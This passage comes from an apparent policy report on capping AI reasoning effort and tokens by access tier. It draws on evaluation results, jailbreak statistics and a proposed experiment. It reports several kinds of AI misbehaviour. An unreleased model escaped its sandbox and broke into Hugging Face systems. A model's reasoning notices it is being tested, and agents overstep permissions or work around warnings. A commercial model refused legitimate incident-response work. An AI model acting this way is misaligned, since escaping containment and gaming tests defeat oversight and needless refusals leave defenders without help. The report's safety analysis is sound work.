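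| Biology, "High" threshold | not given | mostly one attempt, going by the method for Sol and Luna |
| Jailbreaks with fixed prompts | not given | a fixed set of prompts |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | not given | results by number of attempts |

The hacking tests probably cover most of the settings a customer could buy. In the browser test, OpenAI gave Astra web access, the browser's source code and standard research tools, and its experts supervised without suggesting ideas. The model found a working attack in 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. When the experts discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some security features, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

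OpenAI also counts tokens so that parallel attempts can be compared with long ones. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports the best of four attempts and the total tokens used by all four. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks this way, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

The biology results are harder to interpret because the text gives one score for each test and doesn't name an effort setting. A note about estimated costs beside the virology results suggests that OpenAI plotted scores against spending. The missing detail matters little for the "High" threshold, because OpenAI already treats Astra as "High", but it matters more for the "Critical" threshold. Astra's score in the table is the better of the scores from its ordinary and helpful-only versions.

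| Test for the "Critical" threshold | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of altered virus shells | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra is far from the threshold on three of the four tests, so more effort would have to raise its scores a great deal to change the conclusion. On virus shells it would need to improve by only 14%. But GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529) and GPT-6 Sol (0.534) scored nearly the same as Astra on this test, though the three models differ in strength, so something other than reasoning may be limiting their scores, such as the data OpenAI provided. One run at maximum effort with a larger token limit would help settle the question.

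The missing reasoning setting matters more for jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that, with the production classifiers off, Astra refused 91.5% of the fixed cybersecurity attacks and 98.2% of those seeking the most severe biological help. It also says that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A reader therefore knows something about the attacker's budget but not how much Astra was reasoning when attacked. In the earlier tests of o1-preview, reused attacks succeeded almost twice as often at the lowest reasoning level as at the highest. If OpenAI tested Astra at maximum effort and the same ratio held, the success rate of the cybersecurity attacks would rise from 8.5% to about 16% at the lowest setting. Astra may behave quite differently, but one result at an unnamed setting is not enough to tell.

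Testing everything at maximum effort would not be enough either, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would with a real user. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were weak evidence about Astra's alignment, and the same caution could apply to refusals.

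New products can add budgets that the original tests didn't include. Later in September, OpenAI released "dots", agents built on Astra that work continuously and have a time budget as well as an effort setting. OpenAI repeated several of its tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year. The time budget had little effect on how often the agent improperly worked around warnings. It did so in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, close to the 17.4% for Astra at maximum effort. But when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent moderately overstepped its permissions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. These tests measure the agent's own conduct, not how much more a criminal could accomplish with a longer time budget.

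### What the rules ask for

The developers' safety frameworks set a higher standard than some of their cards meet. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes capability tests that approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model. The tests should use the highest capability tier of system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available agent software. Read literally, this includes Pro wherever Pro is the most capable setting, so using proxies departs from the framework, and OpenAI should justify it for each type of risk. Its rule for GPT-5.5 partly does so.

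The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a similar approach but did not specify a setting. They required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, and to account for the agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with computation more directly. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The code lists adjusting the computation used at run time as one method. The elicitation should at least match what misusers could realistically manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Evaluators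 should also have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

The code sensibly doesn't require a particular effort setting or number of tokens, since any fixed number would soon be out of date. But this leaves room for disagreement about what a realistic misuser can do. A developer that sells a maximum setting to anyone with a credit card would find it hard to argue that misusers can't use it. It would also be hard to argue that they can't make parallel attempts, which require only patience and a way to choose among the answers.

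### Whether default-setting tests understate the risk

Evaluations run below the highest settings on sale usually understate a model's capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, scores were still rising at budgets far above those of ordinary tests, and raising effort alone often improved scores. The understatement tends to be large for long hacking tasks, and close to zero when the model already solves everything at low effort or lacks knowledge that more reasoning can't supply. In a few cases the default setting gives the best score, so testing only at the highest setting can also understate capability.

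A reader who has only a result at the default setting can compare its distance from the threshold with the gains from larger budgets on other benchmarks. Astra answered 45.4% of the questions about faulty protocols correctly after adjustment for refusals, and the threshold was 54%. Ten more correct answers out of 108 would have put it above the threshold. Larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.3 on the medical conversations of HealthBench. A gain of about 12 points on the protocol questions would more than close the 9-point gap, while a gain of 0.3 would barely reduce it. A reader who doesn't know which benchmark is the better comparison can't rule out that the model would exceed the threshold at a higher setting.

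Attack success does not change with reasoning effort in a consistent way. A test at the default setting may overstate the risk at maximum effort and understate it at low effort, as the tests of o1-preview suggest for known jailbreaks. For some open models, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on, so a test without reasoning understates the risk at every setting that uses it. Effort may make little difference when an attacker can freely reword requests. Readers therefore need separate results for the lowest and highest settings before applying a default result to either.

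The number of attempts can cause more error than the effort setting. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attacks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for prompt injection. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against Sol. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, a single attempt against Astra would succeed about 0.6% of the time. A card that reported only that figure would be accurate, but it would understate the risk from an attacker who makes 15 attempts by a factor of about 14.

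## Deciding whether effort limits should differ by access tier

A developer that sells several effort settings has to decide who may use the highest one. For now, the large American developers sell it to almost anyone who pays. They instead treat users differently by risk mainly in what the model refuses, how closely they monitor each user, and which model answers.

### How developers match access to risk

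OpenAI has the most detailed system. It rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*.

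Defenders use such programs to decide which flaws to fix first and to check that a patch works. OpenAI offers them a vetted route called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now goes by the name Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI gives these rules:

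| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Astra and GPT-6.2 models | Specialist hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | anyone | standard refusals | standard refusals | none |
| Daybreak Blue | verified individuals and organisations | fewer refusals | standard refusals | none |
| Daybreak Red | approved organisations | fewer refusals | fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

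Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations must pass a business identity check, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval.

In OpenAI's tests, reducing refusals greatly increased the share of requests Astra completed. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, up from 2.4% under standard safeguards, and 76.9% of requests for practice attacks on a defender's own systems, up from 7.4%. Blue members can't yet benefit from these higher completion rates, because OpenAI has so far reduced Astra's refusals only for Red.

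OpenAI also restricts accounts it considers higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most "dual-use" security requests (those that could serve either attack or defence), and the monitoring uses more context.

Anthropic has restricted access to whole models. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI discusses this programme in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers that can send a request to a weaker model.

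According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests to Fable models about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. Many requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, as do some about building advanced AI models. In the Claude apps, the switch is automatic, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Programmers have to set up the switch themselves; otherwise, the blocked request ends. Anthropic is considering vetted access to Fable for security and biology research, but its verification programme for security work currently covers only Opus.

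### Who gets the highest effort

None of the access rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to lower a user's effort limit on misuse grounds. OpenAI says it may monitor a suspicious account more, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or suspend or ban the account, but it does not list lowering the effort limit. The closest measure blocks users outside the trusted programme from "scaled agentic vulnerability research", which uses many tokens. The block depends on the task, so these users can still choose maximum effort for anything else.

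Google came closer with Deep Think, its product for long reasoning. According to The Decoder, a separate safety review of the version built on Gemini 2.5 found that it might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons such as biological or chemical ones. Google limited a slower version, which spent hours on each mathematics problem, to selected mathematicians and researchers. In November 2025 it delayed the Gemini 3 version for more safety evaluations. The next month it opened that version to anyone with a $250-a-month subscription (9to5Google, 2025). Access through the programming interface came later, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* offered it only to selected researchers, engineers and enterprises. Google called this early access and did not present it as a safeguard.

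So the customers who pay more get the most effort, and a developer can infer little about their intentions from payment. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute, also depend on payment. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI's customers moved up through its usage tiers by paying totals of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest standard tier. Even 50 requests a minute is enough for 360 agent runs a day at 200 turns per run, although token limits may take effect sooner.

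### Four designs

A developer that wanted to treat effort as a safety matter could choose among four designs. The table uses the factors from the risk formula, where *s* is attack success, *C* is unrestricted capability and *t* is the jailbreak tax.

| Design | Factor it changes | Cost to legitimate users | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort: the same settings and safeguards for everyone | none | none beyond ordinary refusals | unvetted accounts do harm at top effort that tests at the default had ruled out |
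| Tier caps: lower limits for unvetted users | lowers *C*; may raise *s* and *t* | worse results on hard tasks for everyone unvetted | capped users make many more calls per task or open several accounts |
| Subject caps: lower limits when a classifier detects a sensitive topic | lowers *C* on the requests it detects; may raise *s* and *t* there | worse results in biology and security | harmful work turns up in traffic that the classifier passed |
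| Tiered refusals: equal effort, with stricter refusals or monitoring for less trusted users | lowers *s*; monitoring also reduces the number of attempts | more false refusals and interruptions, and less privacy | a new jailbreak or a stolen vetted account gives full-strength help |

Setting the same effort limit for every access tier makes sense for a model whose unrestricted capability stays negligible even at the highest setting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making the least capable systems broadly available, including for anonymous use, and limiting the most capable to vetted organisations. It warns against using concerns about the most capable models to justify restricting the rest.

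A developer that adopts tier caps has to choose what to limit. Capping the effort setting is easy, but the steepest capability curves come from tests that increased the total tokens in a long run. A limit on each run is hard to enforce because the program that controls an agent often runs on the user's own computer, so the user can save the agent's notes, start a new run and continue. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, can't connect requests into a complete run when they arrive through one of its interfaces without a persistent identifier. To cap long work, the developer therefore has to count an account's tokens over days or weeks, and check identities so that people can't start again with a new account.

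Capping effort only on certain subjects leaves most users unaffected. Fable's switch to Opus works much like such a cap, since a weaker model and a lower effort setting both reduce *C*. The switch makes Fable less useful to biologists, and a subject cap could do the same. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research, because its classifiers redirect a large share of dual-use questions. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing sensitive. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

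A classifier can cap reasoning effort only on requests whose subject it recognises. If a role-play persuades the model to discuss an exploit, the classifier can still detect the subject, so the cap still applies. An encoded request, or one split into innocent-looking steps, may get past both the refusals and the classifier, in which case the cap adds no protection after the other safeguards have failed.

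The developer also has to decide whether to tell users about a cap. Fortune (2026) reported that a silent downgrade described in Fable 5's system card drew a backlash from researchers and other users in June 2026, and that Anthropic promised more transparency. A hidden cap is worse for honest users, who may rely on a poor answer without knowing that the full model would have done better. However, a visible cap lets an attacker learn which wordings trigger the classifier. Anthropic now shows users the downgrade but charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, to make systematic probing more expensive.

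Tiered refusals are closest to what OpenAI does now, and Anthropic is also starting to consider account trust in its Opus safeguards. Some evidence suggests that stricter refusals can separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. On a biology test by SecureBio, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra therefore let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol, but refused about 4 more harmless requests in every 100. However, this compares two models rather than two access tiers, and a skilled attacker would disguise such requests.

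Stricter monitoring can also disrupt users who have done nothing wrong. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity in its traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks may interrupt long agent runs even when the work has no obvious link to security.

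### The case for caps

Caps reduce capability most where success rises steeply with the token budget. In AISI's hacking example, a cap of 10 million tokens per task would hold the model to a success rate of about 17.5%, compared with 30% at 50 million. The model could not complete tasks that always need more than 10 million tokens, such as the simulated attack on a company network.

Most people, such as someone asking about a prescription, would not notice a limit in the millions of tokens. It would affect programmers, whose agents can use that many on ordinary software, and they would be the main group asking to be vetted.

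A token limit also doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a clever prompt that gets the model to answer doesn't lift the limit. Ansari judged rate limits adequate against two of the six kinds of adversary to which they apply, and partly effective against the other four. Output filters received five ratings of "inadequate". These are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only a sample of the mechanisms, but they are consistent with the idea that a counter is harder to fool than a classifier.

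Developers can also adjust caps gradually. A user could start with a modest weekly allowance, get more after an identity check and have no special limit after vetting. If an account looked slightly suspicious, the developer could reduce its allowance without banning it. The developer could do this on weaker evidence than a ban would require, because an innocent user loses much less from a reduced allowance than from a closed account.

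### The case against caps

Reducing effort may weaken refusals, so an effort cap could raise attack success by more than it reduces the usefulness of the answers. A developer can avoid part of this problem by limiting each account's total tokens instead of the effort of each reply, so that the model still reasons fully about whether to help.

Attackers can also make up for lower effort by making more calls. They can retry, refine the prompt after each failure, or pass notes from one short run to the next. This works best when they can check each answer, and less well on problems that need one long line of thought, such as those in FrontierMath. How well it works for hacking probably varies by task.

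An effort cap would make little difference to some attackers. In the invented example with fixed spending, an attacker who faced no bans did best at low effort, so a cap at the default effort would not affect them. If the attacker faced bans, the cap would lower their chance of getting useful help only from 19% to 16%.

Open-weight models limit what any effort cap can achieve, because no developer can cap a model that someone else runs. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own machines after being banned by developers. Others can pick a model that rarely refuses, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and won't need a jailbreak. If a capped commercial model is less useful to an attacker than the best open-weight model at full effort, the attacker will switch to the open-weight model.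 Lowering the cap further would then take capability only from people who follow the rules. An assessor should therefore measure the best open-weight model first and treat its performance as the level below which lowering a cap does no further good.

A fixed token limit also becomes less restrictive as models improve. On SRE-Bench, Astra needed about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit that stopped the older model halfway through an attack might let the newer one finish.

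### The "safety penalty" for defenders

Bianco is mainly concerned about how restrictions affect security teams. These teams lose time, called the "safety penalty", when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate work such as analysing malware, while attackers using other models avoid this delay.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested with its safeguards removed escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company changed to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco notes that Hugging Face could do this because hosting such models is its business, whereas most organisations lack the expertise to change models during a crisis.

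The incident involved a refusal, not an effort cap. With a cap, Hugging Face would have received an answer, but perhaps a worse one. In some ways that is more dangerous, because an analyst who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while a shallow analysis may miss the attacker's second way in without the analyst noticing.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, raises the same objection to caps. It lists limits on run-time computation among the controls that affect a model's general abilities. These controls are easy for developers to apply but crude, because they also make the model less useful for defence. Controls aimed at particular hacking capabilities interfere less with other uses, though some still need research.

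Vetted access addresses part of Bianco's argument. Daybreak Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, and in OpenAI's tests it raised Astra's completion rate for vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100%. An approved team could keep working where an ordinary customer would get a refusal, and if effort were capped, the same approval could lift the cap.

The reply is weaker for a team that has not applied for access before the attack. OpenAI has to check the organisation, an administrator has to switch the access on, and even after approval a change can need about 15 minutes to take effect. Individuals can't apply for Red, the only tier that reduces refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models. Schools and small hospitals may have nobody to apply. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests prioritising security providers and software suppliers, whose work protects many such organisations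 at once.

It also recommends giving selected defenders extra computation and higher rate limits. This widens the gap between defenders and attackers by helping defenders find and fix flaws first, and it takes nothing from ordinary users. It doesn't reduce attackers' capability, and the main expense is computing power.

The evidence best supports tiered refusals for a developer that has to choose now. Changing Astra's refusals affected exploit requests in OpenAI's tests far more than lowering the effort setting affected Shi and colleagues' security task. OpenAI's tests use undisguised requests, so they overstate how well refusals protect against someone with a working jailbreak. A token allowance could be a useful second barrier against that attacker, provided they can't get around it with repeated calls.

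### An experiment that would decide

The dispute depends on whether an attacker with a capped account can get the same result as one with an uncapped account by spending the same money on more calls. The experiment should compare capped and uncapped accounts at equal spending, on both harmful and legitimate tasks.

| Account | What it may use |
|---|---|
| Uncapped | any effort setting and runs of any length |
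| Capped | default effort or lower, at most 2 million tokens per run, and as many runs as the money buys |

Each account gets $26 per task. At the prices used earlier, that buys one run of 200 turns, or about four runs of 60 turns that each stay under 2 million tokens. The capped account may carry notes from one run to the next, since a real attacker would. Testers should tune the agent software separately for each account, with the same tuning budget, because software designed for one long run would make the capped account look weaker than it is.

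For the harmful tasks, the agent could try to write working exploits for 200 recently disclosed software flaws, using sealed copies of the affected programs. For 100 of the legitimate tasks, it would find and fix flaws from the same set. The other 100 should be ordinary programming and data analysis, because a tier cap affects everyone in the tier. A program can check nearly all the results. Biology would need a separate version with harmless procedures and realistic feedback after each step.

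Testers should evaluate the safeguards separately. OpenAI reports that previously known jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits with Astra on ExploitBench. If testers used only a protected model, the capped and uncapped accounts might both score zero, and the testers would learn nothing about the cap. They should run the harmful tasks on a version without refusals, then measure attack success and bans at both effort levels on the protected version, and combine the results for each task. Outsiders can run the test without refusals on an open-weight model. They can also simulate a capped account on any commercial model by avoiding the higher effort settings, although they need the provider's permission for the attacks.

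If the uncapped account solves 30% of the harmful tasks and the capped one 17.5%, about 180 independent tasks per account give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running 400 tasks on each account would cost at most 400 × 2 × $26 = $20,800. Another $52,000 would cover repeating 50 tasks of each kind at $260 per task, to show whether a richer attacker can close the gap. The tests of attack success would cost extra.

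These invented results show how the experiment could settle the question:

| Outcome | Harmful tasks solved, uncapped → capped | Legitimate tasks solved, uncapped → capped | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls replace effort | 30% → 28% | 80% → 72% | reject the cap |
| The cap affects mainly attackers | 30% → 18% | 80% → 79% | adopt it for unvetted users, if attack success doesn't rise |
| Both lose | 30% → 18% | 80% → 72% | depends on who is under the cap |

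The last outcome needs one more calculation. Let *L* be the number of legitimate tasks under the cap for each harmful one, *V* the value of completing a legitimate task, and *D* the expected damage from a completed harmful one. If attack success is the same for both accounts and every harmful task gets past the safeguards, the cap is worth having when

0.12 × *D* > 0.08 × *L* × *V*.

Suppose a legitimate task is worth $50. If the cap covers all unvetted users and only one task in 100,000 is harmful, *D* has to exceed about $3.3 million to justify the cap. If the cap covers only traffic in which about one task in 100 is harmful, *D* has to exceed only about $3,300. Choosing whom to cap can therefore matter more than choosing the limit. If safeguards already stop most attacks, the cap has less harm left to prevent, and both figures rise in proportion. A general cap would be hard to justify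 for ordinary cybercrime but might be justified for attacks that could cause a catastrophe.

Two more accounts would make the result more useful. One would use the best open-weight model at full effort on the same budget. If it solved 20% of the harmful tasks, the attacker would switch to it, and the cap would reduce their success rate by 10 percentage points instead of 12. The other would have no cap but stricter refusals. If it blocked as much harm as the capped account and completed more of the legitimate tasks, the developer would have no reason to prefer the cap.

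Before seeing the results, the developer should decide what losses it would accept. It should also repeat the experiment for each major model, because the answer for one model may not hold for a successor that needs fewer tokens or behaves differently at the same effort setting.
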